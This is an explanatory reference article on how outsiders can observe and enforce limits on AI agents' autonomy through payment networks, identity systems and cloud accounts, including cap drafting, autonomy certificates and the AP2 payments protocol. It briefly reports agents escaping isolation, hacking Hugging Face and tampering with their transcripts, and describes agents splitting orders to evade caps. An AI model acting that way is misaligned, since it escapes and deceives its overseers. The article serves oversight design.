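# Observing the authority delegated to AI agents through payments, identity systems and cloud accounts

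## Limits on agent autonomy and the outside systems agents use

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. Most of today's agents combine a language model with software that runs the model in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before planning the next one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop to distinguish an agent from an ordinary prompt.

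Companies already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code. Each company decides how much its agents may do before a person has to approve, and outsiders normally cannot see what it decided. But some of what agents do has to pass through banks and card networks, login services, cloud companies, or registries that issue codes for agents. These organizations keep records and can refuse requests. How far can an outsider use these organizations to find out, or to impose, limits on what agents do alone?

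An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for, and its delegated authority is what the principal permits it to do in the principal's name. A department store's buyer, for example, uses the store's power to make contracts and oversteps by signing one the store never authorized. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. On this view, an agent needs no entitlement of its own because it exercises one its user already holds. It oversteps if it uses the user's task to scrape training data for the company behind its model.

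Autonomy is how far an agent acts without human involvement. An autonomy cap is a limit on what agents may do without a human's approval, such as "no purchase above $5,000 unless the finance manager confirms it".

### Autonomy and capability

An agent's autonomy is distinct from its capability, which is how well it performs. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, distinguishes the two by what one would measure, with benchmark scores for capability and independence from the user for autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. It describes five versions of one example agent, all with the same model, computer and request, in which the user's role shrinks from operating the agent to watching it.

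*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a review procedure built at ExxonMobil on the distinction between what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do. Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets the highest autonomy they will consider. They then ask how much damage it could cause, whether anyone could undo its actions and who would be accountable for them, and they may settle on a lower level. Reviewers chose a lower level for a data engineering agent that the company runs. The paper compares agents to employees, who may be fully able to do a task alone and still need a signature first.

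Having a tool does not give an agent permission to use it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that could build a valid request to a broker but has no authority to place orders. An outsider can therefore infer very little from a model's capability about what its principal lets it do.

### Why cap autonomy, and why look from outside

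In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank, notes that "pacing" could cover many policies. The AI Futures Project (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offers four: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, a rule that only models of a certain age may do AI research, and a ceiling on the risk that outside assessors attribute to each company. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes that to enforce such rules a regulator would have to observe how a company classifies its computing, which model its researchers use, or the hazard of catastrophe itself. Little of that is visible from outside, so the AI Futures Project wants auditors with extensive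 access inside the companies.

Another approach is to limit what AI systems can do on their own. The AI researcher John Schulman proposed this in the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* as an alternative to a pause. Strong systems would have to ask a human before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone, and the human would have to understand the reasons. In the essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre likewise accepts general and powerful systems if guarantees limit the scope of what they do on their own. The appeal is that people still benefit from a strong model's analysis but make the important decisions at human speed.

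Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that an agent's effect on the world depends first on its control, meaning the actions it can carry out with its permissions, tools and access, and that more intelligence only improves its choice among them. In Luuk's simulation, agents make progress by testing hypotheses, and some steps can require a wait for authorization. In a fast digital setting, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as a regular one without these waits and 2.8 times as fast with them. The advantage shrank because the stronger agent wastes little time on dead ends, so waiting takes up a larger share of its total time. This is a stylized model, not a measurement of real agents.

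Schulman expected a lot of pressure to drop the approvals because they slow things down, and thought a worse flaw was that regulators might use them to keep AI out of work it should do. Luuk concedes that limiting intelligence also delayed progress in every simulated scenario, and warns that purely digital actions, such as machine-speed financial transfers or cloud changes made with a stolen or borrowed credential, can finish before anyone intervenes. Both kinds of action run through outside companies, so the timing of a check at those companies matters as much as its accuracy.

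A cap that an organization sets for itself is usually a setting in the software around the model, which is where Reid and colleagues place approval pauses. Whoever switched the pauses on can switch them off without anyone outside learning of it. Published documentation is a poor substitute for seeing these settings directly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents, all of them publicly offered products, and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Practice can also change fast. Outsiders know of one example because Anthropic published figures, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), on how much of its research and development work its AI systems did on their own while people supervised only at a high level. The share rose from 1% in March 2026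 to 26% by August.

Agents can also break a cap that nobody has changed. In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 agents inside OpenAI, each meant to work in isolation on cybersecurity tests, coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without authorization and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues. This matters for checking a cap because an agent may be able to alter a log kept on the systems it runs on. A record at another company is at least a second copy, which the agent would have to reach separately.

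### Four kinds of checkpoint

A checkpoint is another party's system that an agent's action must pass through. Suppose a furniture importer has an agent that forecasts demand each month.

The agent first logs in to the firm's order records. An identity provider, a service that authenticates users and software, checks the agent's account and issues an access token, a short-lived digital credential that lets software use a service. The token's scope, the list of actions it permits, lets the agent read orders but not change them.

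Next it goes to a supplier of market data, which asks automated visitors to identify themselves. The agent presents an agent identifier, a code that marks it as an agent and can be traced to its principal. The supplier can check with the code's registry that the code is genuine. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe such a system as a proposal and call existing efforts early-stage, so an agent is less likely to meet this checkpoint today than the other three.

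The agent then pays $4,000 for the data. The bank and the payment network record the amount, the payee and the time. They may also receive a mandate, a signed digital record of what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay. If the finance manager approved limits last month and the agent completes the purchase alone today, the transaction is a human-not-present payment.

Finally, the agent rents a server to run the forecast. The cloud company starts the server under the importer's account and logs the credential used to make the request. The company may have verified the importer's identity, in a know-your-customer check, before opening the account.

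None of the four organizations has seen the whole errand. The bank does not know that a server exists, and the cloud company does not know what the data cost. Chan, Ezell and colleagues note in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that a service provider knows only the part of an agent's output that concerns its own service, whereas the company running the agent can in principle see everything. Reid and colleagues add that each organization's logs and identity systems cover only that organization and are not combined by default. The definition also excludes some systems that look like checkpoints, such as a login server run by the importer itself, because its logins are internal records.

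Observing a cap at a checkpoint means reading the records there to judge whether agents stayed within it. Enforcing a cap means making an action fail or wait unless a human has approved it. A bank that holds every payment above $5,000 until the finance manager confirms it is enforcing a cap, even if no outsider inspects its books. A regulator with a year of that bank's records can observe the cap but learns of a breach only after the money has gone. The bank must decide on a request within moments and may know nothing else about the agent, while the regulator can take months and compare the payment with the cloud company's log. Chan, Ezell and colleagues see service providers as possible enforcers because a financial institution, for example, could turn away agents that lack an identifier from a trusted source.

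### Five conditions for an outside check

Whether an outsider can check a particular action against a cap depends on five conditions. This set of conditions is original to this reference, though each draws on difficulties others have described.

1. The action crosses a checkpoint. Much of what agents do never leaves the principal's own machines. Other actions take a route with no gatekeeper: Hadfield and colleagues point out that cryptocurrencies have no identity layer and little oversight, so an agent paying from its own wallet may never touch a bank. The position is better for access to particular resources. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling delegation, observes that it is hard to constrain everything an agent might do and more tractable to constrain which resources it can reach.

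2. The action is recognizable as an agent's. An agent that uses an employee's password looks like the employee. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents they examined do not by default disclose to third parties that they are AI, and an agent can operate a website by imitating a person's clicks. A broadly worded cap gets around part of this. If the rule covers every payment from an account, whoever or whatever starts it, the checker need not know which ones an agent made.

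3. The action is traceable to a principal. Shared credentials defeat this, as do agents that serve several users at once. Tracing does not require publicity. Under the scheme of Hadfield and colleagues, the identifier works like a license plate: it means little to the other party in a transaction, but the registry can link it to a legally responsible person.

4. The action carries or reveals the authority behind it. For an autonomy cap that includes whether a human approved this action, and a bare payment entry of $4,000 leaves that open. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that delegation needs a verifiable scope and also rules for maintaining it as the work changes. Without such rules a checker may read a permission that was accurate when the task began and out of date when the money moved. Sub-delegation, an agent passing some of its authority to another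 agent, makes that more likely.

5. The operator of the checkpoint records the action where someone entitled to check can look. Banks and cloud companies hold plenty of records that no outsider has a right to see, and some AI services promise business customers not to keep logs at all. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting access by how much detail a record contains and by how many records a party may see, because a full account of what someone's agents did comes close to a full account of that person.

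Observing a cap requires all five conditions, apart from the exception under the second. Enforcing a cap is less demanding on the fifth, since a bank can refuse a payment without keeping a record that others may read. It is more demanding on the fourth, because the bank must know at the moment of payment whether a human has approved it.

### Authority granted and authority used

Mandates, token scopes and cloud permissions show the authority an agent has been granted, while payments, logins and rented servers show the authority it has used. Granted authority gives only an upper bound on the agent's autonomy and used authority only a lower bound, but people often mistake one for the other.

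If the bank's records show that the importer's agent paid $4,000 and that nobody approved the payment, then the agent was able to spend at least $4,000 without approval, and might have been able to spend ten times as much. This doesn't establish that the agent was permitted to make the payment, because it may have overstepped, as the department store's buyer did.

Suppose the payment network holds a signed mandate for $10,000 and refuses anything beyond it. The mandate limits only spending through that network. The agent also holds a cloud credential, and the cloud company bills the importer at the end of the month without consulting the mandate. If an agent has *n* routes for spending and an enforced limit *L* on each, the most it can spend alone is *L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ. With a $3,000 limit on the cloud account and no other routes, the importer's agent can spend between $4,000 and $13,000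 without a human. If one route has no limit, or the checker does not know that it exists, the checker cannot set an upper figure. The signed limit can also be higher than what the agent is allowed to spend on a given day. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* distinguishes the ceiling that a principal declares from the effective authority a system grants within it, which can shrink as conditions change.

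An unapproved payment of $6,000 breaks the cap of $5,000 per purchase. A year of payments under $5,000 is consistent with the cap but is weak evidence that it holds, since the agent may have had no reason to spend more. The $10,000 mandate is harder to judge. If the cap limits what agents actually spend, the importer has kept it so far. If it limits what they are allowed to spend, the importer may have broken it by signing the mandate, unless the manager's signature counts as human approval of every payment made under it.

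## Writing a cap that an outsider can check

The importer's $10,000 mandate was hard to judge because the importer never defined approval or said whether the cap covers what agents spend or what they are authorized to spend. Careful drafting settles these points before anyone checks bank records. Many promises are much vaguer. No record at a bank or cloud company could contradict "Our agents are supervised," because it fits both a firm whose manager confirms every order and one whose manager glances at a dashboard once a week.

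An official-looking certificate may add little. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for registering AI systems, distinguishes certifying a company's AI management system from examining whether a particular system kept to its mandate. The certification is evidence only of the company's process for governing its agents. An assessor who examines an agent's conduct needs written limits to compare it with.

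Calder, an invented distributor of laboratory supplies, has a purchasing agent that buys gloves, glassware and packaging. Calder's first draft of a cap lets the agent pay up to $1,000 at a time without approval and $10,000 a month, and forbids it to open cloud accounts or create other agents. This is far better than just calling the agent "supervised", but almost every phrase still leaves a loophole.

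### Seven clauses

The drafter of a cap has to specify seven things: the amount per action, the running total, the permitted counterparties, the duration, the reversibility of actions, the right to sub-delegate, and human approval. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) gives most of these a field in a signed, machine-readable authorization that covers any tool an agent uses, not only payments. The system is still under construction and has no test results, but one of its design rules also suits a cap written in prose. The rule allows only simple tests, such as whether a number falls within a range or a name is on a list, so that each takes only one line to explain.

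The first problem is the phrase "at a time", because an agent that needs $2,700 of glassware can get around the cap by placing three orders of $900. An Army rule on US government purchase cards, *Use of the Government commercial purchase card*, forbids cardholders to split a requirement into several purchases merely to avoid the rules that apply above a threshold. GSA SmartPay's bulletin *Effective October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment*, which announced a $15,000 threshold for small federal purchases, likewise defines such a purchase by its aggregate amount. An outsider can see payments but not the requirements behind them, so Calder counts everything the agent pays one payee in one day as a single payment. The agent could still spread the order over three days, but a bank can apply the rule with data it already has.

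The running total needs a period and a definition of what counts. Calder chooses calendar months because its bank statements use them. It accepts that the agent could spend $20,000 in two days by paying ten suppliers $1,000 each on January 31 and ten more on February 1. It also decides that only payments nobody approved individually count towards the $10,000. If *P* is everything the agent paid in a month and *A* is the part that a person approved payment by payment, the clause requires *P* − *A* ≤ $10,000. A checker who finds *P* = $8,000 needs no approval records for this clause, but one who finds *P* = $13,400 must see approvals worth at least $3,400. "Pay" includes charges that Calder settles later, such as a monthly cloud bill. Somebody has to keep this count, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that shared limits depend on mechanisms that track what has already happened.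 If Calder uses cards from two banks, neither bank can keep the full count.

Limits on counterparties also have a precedent in purchase cards. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) restricts where its cardholders can buy by merchant category code, a number for the type of business. Merchants pick their own codes, so the restriction depends on them describing themselves accurately. A list of named payees is stricter, although a payment to an online marketplace may not reveal the actual seller. Calder's ban on opening cloud accounts is also a limit on counterparties. As worded, it doesn't stop the agent from starting servers in an account Calder already has, but those charges count towards the monthly total.

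A limit on duration can mean an expiry date, which is easy to check because mandates and access tokens often carry one. *Overlaying Governance* gives the example of a delegation that expires after ten seconds. People also use "duration" for how long an agent works before a person looks at its results. A bank can't tell whether an agent was supervised during twelve hours of work, so a limit on unattended time needs its own clause.

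"Reversible" causes more trouble. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would give agents standing permissions for routine tasks with low stakes and high reversibility, so the word can help decide which tasks get those permissions. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that reversibility is a property of the action, not of the person who authorizes it, so a manager's signature does not make a payment refundable. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits changes to a software repository, which people can roll back, with one that sends control commands to a chemical process. A drafter should therefore replace the adjective with a test, such as orders that the seller will cancel free of charge within 14 days. A payment entry doesn't contain the cancellation terms, so the checker would need the sales contract.

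Racioppi has the principal state whether an agent may delegate its authority further and to what depth. Each delegation must keep or narrow the parent's authority, so a sub-agent cannot receive more tools, a longer validity period or a looser approval rule than its parent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* is stricter and allows only the subset of resources that the sub-task needs. Narrowing alone does not limit total spending. If Calder's agent created five sub-agents with $10,000 each, none would have a higher limit than its parent, but together they could spend $50,000. The limit has to apply to one shared counter, and Racioppi lists how quotas interact with delegation as an open design point.

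Calder avoids the problem by banning sub-agents, but outsiders will struggle to check the ban. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes sub-agents that call tools with a credential identifying the software they run on but not the user. The resulting action is authentic, but the credential doesn't link it to the original authorization. If six agents at Calder shared one credential, they would look like one agent to outsiders.

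The last clause, on approval, needs to specify who approves, what they approve and when. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an agent's user as a human or another AI agent, so "user approval" could come from a program. A standing mandate like the one the importer's finance manager signed approves a budget, and Calder decides that it does not count as approval of any single payment. Timing matters because Racioppi's design lets a principal ratify an action after the system has denied or escalated it, by adding a new log entry and leaving the old one in place. That is sensible bookkeeping, but under a cap that requires prior approval, a late ratification should count as evidence of a breach.

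| Clause | Example wording | Checkpoint that could hold evidence | What leaves no evidence there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount per action | At most $1,000 to one payee in one day | Bank or payment network | The reason for several smaller orders |
| Running total | At most $10,000 in a calendar month | Each bank, for its own accounts; cloud company, for its own bills | Spending by a route the checker does not know |
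| Counterparties | Listed payees only; no new cloud accounts | Bank or payment network; cloud company | The seller behind a marketplace |
| Duration | Authority ends on December 31 | Identity provider or payment network | How long the agent ran before anyone looked |
| Reversibility | Only orders with free cancellation for 14 days | Usually none | The cancellation terms, which are in the sales contract |
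| Sub-delegation | The agent creates no other agents | Identity provider or registry, if the new agent gets its own credential or identifier | A sub-agent that shares its parent's credential |
| Human approval | A named employee confirms the payment first | Bank or payment network, if the confirmation passes through it | A click in the firm's own software; whether the employee read anything |

Calder leaves out a supplier list, an end date and a refund rule, because it wants the agent to shop around all year. Its finished cap has six parts:

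1. Without approval, the agent pays any one payee no more than $1,000 in a day.
2. Payments that nobody approved individually add up to no more than $10,000 in a calendar month, across every card, account and bill that Calder settles.
3. The agent opens no cloud accounts.
4. The agent creates no other agents and lends its credentials to none.
5. Approval means that a named employee has seen the payee and the amount, and has confirmed that payment before it goes out.
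6. Calder gives the agent no card, mandate or credential that would let it do more than this.

The sixth part applies the cap to the authority the agent is granted. If Calder gives the agent a card that can pay $5,000 at a time without approval, Calder has broken the cap even if the agent never spends more than $200.

### Five levels of autonomy

A drafter could instead cite one of the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which are named after the user's role. The example task is a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

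At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and does most of it while the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a document on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's draft plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any moment. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and works over long stretches and asks the user for preferences or expert knowledge. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take control. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when something blocks it, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs approval. The user can list in advance which actions need approval. At level 5 the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

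*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the scale to rate the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, and Staufer and colleagues applied it to the 30 products in their index. But a single level per agent is too coarse for a cap. Calder's agent is at level 5 when it buys $300 of gloves and at level 4 when it buys a $3,000 centrifuge. Staufer and colleagues found similar variation in one chat product, which was at level 1 in ordinary conversation and at levels 3 to 5 in its research mode.

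The same number can also mean different things on different scales. Level 3 is the consultant level here, but in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) it is the top level, where an agent operates fully autonomously inside its limits and reports afterwards. At ExxonMobil, Zheng and colleagues use level 3 for supervised action. A company's promise to stay "at level 3" therefore means very little unless the company names the scale.

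### The autonomy certificate

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates. Each certificate is a digital document that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its technical specification (model, prompts and tools) and the environment it works in. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluator METR, or a company.

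The developer first gives the issuer an autonomy case and a working copy of the agent, privately deployed for testing. An autonomy case is a structured argument that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. It is modeled on a safety case, which sets out objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence, and the scope in which the arguments hold. In a level 4 case for Calder's agent, the objective might be that the agent never pays a supplier more than $1,000 in a day without a signature. The argument would be that the payment tool rejects unsigned payments above that limit, and the evidence would be a log of test purchases. The scope would be this model, these tools and Calder's usual suppliers.

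The issuer then runs its own private evaluations against the objectives in the case. If the agent meets them, the issuer grants a certificate for that level. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it. If the agent doesn't meet the objectives, the issuer asks for a revised agent, a revised case, or both.

A certificate covers only the specification and environment that the issuer tested. If the developer adds a tool that can alter a database, or moves the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, the agent may face situations that the tests didn't cover. The developer must then repeat the certification procedure, though the issuer can speed it up for a minor update.

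*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), discussing certificates for agents in general, finds no formal protocol for the certificate life cycle, including emergency withdrawal and what happens to an agent's contracts while its certificate is suspended. Certificate renewal also depends on somebody noticing a relevant change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. Test results for a trading agent can remain genuine but stop applying when markets turn volatile, even if nobody has changed the agent. Calder could face a less obvious version of this problem if a supplier started renewing orders automatically each month. A $900 order would then commit the firm to $900 every month, although the agent and its tools had not changed and the certificate still looked current.

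### Assisted evaluation

An issuer needs a way to find out which level an agent is at. Ordinary benchmarks measure only capability, so Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose an assisted evaluation, in which a standby user helps the agent and records the help given. The user can be a person or, in a simulation, another AI agent.

In the first round the agent gets no help, and if it reaches a success threshold *T* on all the main tasks, the evaluator rates it level 5. Otherwise the user starts giving approvals and rejections, as a level 4 user would. If that isn't enough, the user adds the advice of a level 3 consultant, and so on down the levels. The evaluator assigns the level that matches the kind of help the agent was getting when it succeeded. A level 1 rating takes five rounds, so an evaluator can save effort by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down.

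The level assigned to an agent depends on the success threshold *T*. If *p*(ℓ) is the agent's success rate when the user does no more than level ℓ allows, the evaluation assigns the highest ℓ for which *p*(ℓ) ≥ *T* on every task. For example, an agent that succeeds 82% of the time alone and 95% of the time with approvals is a level 5 agent if *T* is 80% and a level 4 agent if *T* is 90%.

The procedure also measures how much help an agent needs to do well, whereas a cap concerns how far the agent goes unsupervised. A purchasing agent that orders the wrong gloves unless someone guides it could be rated level 2 or 3, even if Calder had set it up to spend money without asking. Related benchmarks also focus on success. *HAS-Bench* (2026) counts the tasks that an agent fails alone but completes with human help, though it also scores whether the agent's requests for authorization are well timed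 or excessive. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measures how many tasks an agent completes within a given number of human interventions, and assumes that the human would approve every request.

To test Calder's cap, the tester would instead give the agent a $1,400 order, leave its request for approval unanswered, and see whether it pays. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a similar test, in which certifiers check whether an agent completes a task within its authorized limits and leaves a reviewable record. It also proposes certifying each task separately, so that permission to compare product listings does not extend to paying for the products, and applying stricter standards to irreversible or financially material actions.

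### The certified agent and the one at work

Even a good test describes only the agent that the issuer tested. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build their own agents from templates. Breeze requires human approval for actions by default, but the business can change that, and agents that start automatically when data changes can run in the background without approval. An issuer that certified the default would mislead anyone who relied on the certificate to judge a particular customer. Certifying the loosest setting the product allows would be accurate but nearly useless, because every customer would get level 5. The remaining choice is to certify each customer's setup, which would require many more certificates and a new one whenever somebody changed a setting.

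Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent that screened customers for a Vietnamese bank, in a trial where its decisions had no effect. It missed two matches on a United Nations sanctions list because one misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Their trust certificate is narrower than an autonomy certificate. It covers one version of an agent, within a defined set of permissions, rules and subject areas, and gives a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. In their pilot, the test scenarios they generated covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, against 33.1% for the more common method of inventing user personas. About half of the requirements still went untested.

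The distinction between levels 4 and 5 is another weak point. Feng, McDonald and Zhang compare an agent that can earn revenue entirely alone with one that first needs a simple approval from its user. A company's safety policy might treat the first as much more dangerous, yet the risks are similar if the user will approve regardless. They use this example to argue against pass-or-fail capability thresholds, and they think certificates would help researchers study such cases. But the example is also a reason not to read a certificate as a measure of risk, because a level 4 certificate does not show how carefully anyone approves. The paper leaves open how to keep users from approving without checking.

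### Reading the code, and a second axis

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) assess agents by reading their code, without running them. They graded ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, on five attributes: what the agent can do, where it runs, how its interactions are organized, whether it consults a human, and whether anyone can observe it. A few settings determine much of the grading. One AutoGen parameter sets whether an agent seeks human input always, only when it is about to finish, or never, and seven of the ten applications were graded "never".

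Three raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.30 for what the agent can do, the attribute closest to a spending cap. Cihon and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to developers adding their own tools, which makes the code harder to review. Most developers kept the framework's default settings, but one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that confines an agent's code to a protected container.

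A regulator with access to Calder's code could look directly for the approval step in part 5 of the cap, without relying on a test. But it could miss behavior that appears only when the agent runs, as Cihon and colleagues acknowledge, and the code in a repository may differ from the code on the live system. Neither code inspection nor certification observes the agent at work, and a bank observes it only when it makes a payment.

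Safin and Balta offer a way to see which parts of a cap suit a bank, by rating autonomy and agency separately on five levels each. Agency is what a system can perceive and affect. It rises from reasoning over supplied text, through safe local tools, read-only access to outside sources and easily reversible changes such as drafts, to actions that are costly to undo, including payments. Calder's agent is at the top level of agency whether it pays $40 or $4,000, and only its autonomy changes at $1,000. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also separate the two properties but treat them as independent. Safin and Balta think they constrain each other in practice, since an agent with fewer people to correct it has to be given less agency. Delegating a step to a sub-agent also raises autonomy, because the sub-agent replaces a person who would have handled it.

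One of Safin and Balta's examples is a public body's system for sorting incoming mail. Its designers barred the agent from writing to records outside its task and at first considered having an expert approve every dispatch. As the classifier improved, they left that step out, and now only low-confidence items go to an expert. The system runs at level 5 for most mail and level 4 for the rest. Safin and Balta rely on worked examples and sketched curves, so their claim that the axes constrain each other is plausible design advice but is not backed by measurement.

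Agency is the easier axis to check from outside. A bank knows how much a card can spend, and a cloud company knows what a credential can do, but neither may know whether a person approved an action. It therefore helps to write as much of a cap as possible as limits on agency. Calder could replace its approval rule for larger payments with a card that refuses them, and have a manager place those orders personally. The card limit would then be evidence for the clause, and nobody would have to prove that a manager had approved a payment. But the agent could no longer complete a large purchase, even with the manager's approval, and the rule would fail if the agent got hold of the manager's login.

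## Reading an agent's authority from payment records

Payment companies built card systems for a human who clicks "buy" on a website, so a card payment doesn't show whether a person approved the purchase. Several of these companies are now working on ways to record what an agent's user authorized.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets out in detail how this could work. Google announced it in September 2025 and donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards. The version Google released then added support for human-not-present payments, as Nawrocki (2026) reported in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads takes over its behavior, so the protocol treats every language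 model as a potential attacker. Deterministic code must therefore check each payment, even where a company uses a language model for the rest of its role.

### Roles and mandates

The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds goods, assembles an order and pays for it.
- The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, holds the payment details and releases them only if the agent has authority to use them.
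- The merchant checks that the agent may buy these particular items.
- The merchant payment processor handles the charge for the merchant and checks that the payment credential covers this order.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves what the agent may do. No language model may run it.

The card network and the issuer, which is the bank that gave the customer the card, stand behind these five.

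Two signed records set out the user's authority. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee, the card and other payment details, and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the network. If the agent will shop on its own, both start as open mandates, which set limits on purchases the agent has not chosen yet. A closed mandate covers one specific order at its final price.

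Suppose Calder lets its purchasing agent buy gloves this way, in what AP2 calls the autonomous mode:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate that lists acceptable gloves and an open payment mandate with a limit of $1,000.
2. The trusted surface displays both to Calder's purchasing manager, who approves them with a fingerprint. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so nobody can use them without the matching private key. The manager then leaves.
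3. The agent finds gloves for $640. The supplier sends it a signed copy of the order.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the supplier's signed order, which is a short code computed from the order that would change if anyone altered it.
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates, checks the $640 against the limits, and issues a payment token for the purchase.
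6. The supplier receives the token and the two checkout mandates, checks that the gloves are on the list, and starts the payment. Its processor checks the payment mandates.
7. The processor sends a signed receipt to the agent, the credential provider and, in some cases, the network. The supplier sends the agent a receipt for the order.

In the direct mode, the agent assembles the order, then the manager sees the final version and signs the closed mandates. The companies that check a payment receive a closed mandate either way, but the signatures differ. A closed mandate signed with the agent's key and accompanied by an open mandate indicates a human-not-present payment, while one signed with the manager's credential shows that a person approved this order at this price. Part 5 of Calder's cap depends on this difference.

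The signature's reliability depends on who vouches for it, and AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer such as a bank gives the user a digital credential that produces the signature. In the other, the company that supplies the agent asks the user for consent and then signs with its own key. A "direct" payment under the second arrangement shows that the supplier attests that a person approved it. If Calder built the agent itself and merchants accepted Calder as the supplier, Calder would be vouching for its own compliance.

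Even an outside credential may not identify the employee. The documentation's example discloses the last four digits of the card, a code for the network and an identifier for the credential. These point to a card, but Calder's cap requires approval from a named employee, so a checker would also need Calder's list of who holds which credential.

### Payment constraints

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight constraints for open payment mandates. Several match clauses in Calder's cap, though not exactly.

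| Constraint | Test at each payment | Use for Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The payment lies between a minimum and a maximum, in the right currency | Limits one payment to $1,000, but not one payee to $1,000 a day |
| Budget | This payment plus earlier ones under the same mandate stay within a total | Limits the total to $10,000, but does not reset each month |
| Agent recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last use, and the number of uses is within a maximum | Can space payments out, from daily to annually |
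| Allowed payees | The payee is on a list | None, because Calder wants the agent to shop around |
| Allowed payment instruments | The card or account is on a list | Can confine the agent to one card |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | The company that starts the payment for the user is on a list | Little |
| Execution date | The payment falls within a time window | Can tie a mandate to one calendar month |
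| Reference | The payment belongs to a particular open checkout mandate | Ties the money to the approved goods |

Calder can combine parts 1 and 2 of its cap in a single mandate only if the mandate is stricter than the cap. A mandate with a maximum of $1,000 per payment, a budget of $10,000, a daily frequency and a window of one month would keep the agent within both parts, but would limit it to one purchase a day across all suppliers. One mandate per supplier would allow several purchases a day, but each mandate would have its own budget, so Calder would have to divide the $10,000 among suppliers in advance. That would undermine the purpose of letting the agent shop around.

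AP2 lets companies define new constraints if they specify a name, a data format and a method of evaluation. A limit of $1,000 per payee per day would be easy to define. A company that receives a constraint it doesn't recognize must treat the check as failed, so an agent could not avoid the new rule by going to a provider with old software. The purchase would fail or go back to a person for approval.

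The units of limits in raw mandates are also unclear. The standard defines the amount range in whole numbers of the currency's smallest unit, so $1,000 would appear as 100000, but the example beside that definition has a maximum of 100.50. The budget example is 1000.00, and its definition doesn't mention cents. Until the standard specifies the units consistently, a checker could misread a limit by a factor of 100.

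### What each party sees

The supplier in the glove purchase learns which goods Calder's agent bought and can confirm that Calder permitted them. It doesn't receive the payment mandate, so it may not know about the $1,000 limit. The credential provider sees the amount, the payee and the payment limits, but it receives only the hash of the order, so it can't tell that the goods were gloves. The processor also checks the payment mandates.

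What the issuer can see is the least certain. Under the AP2 documentation, the transaction data sent to the network or issuer *may* include signals that an AI agent took part, and the payment mandate *may* go to them as well. Neither is required, so an issuer's record of a fully compliant AP2 payment could look like any other card purchase. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for card payments, says it may consider a standard indicator for agent transactions in later work.

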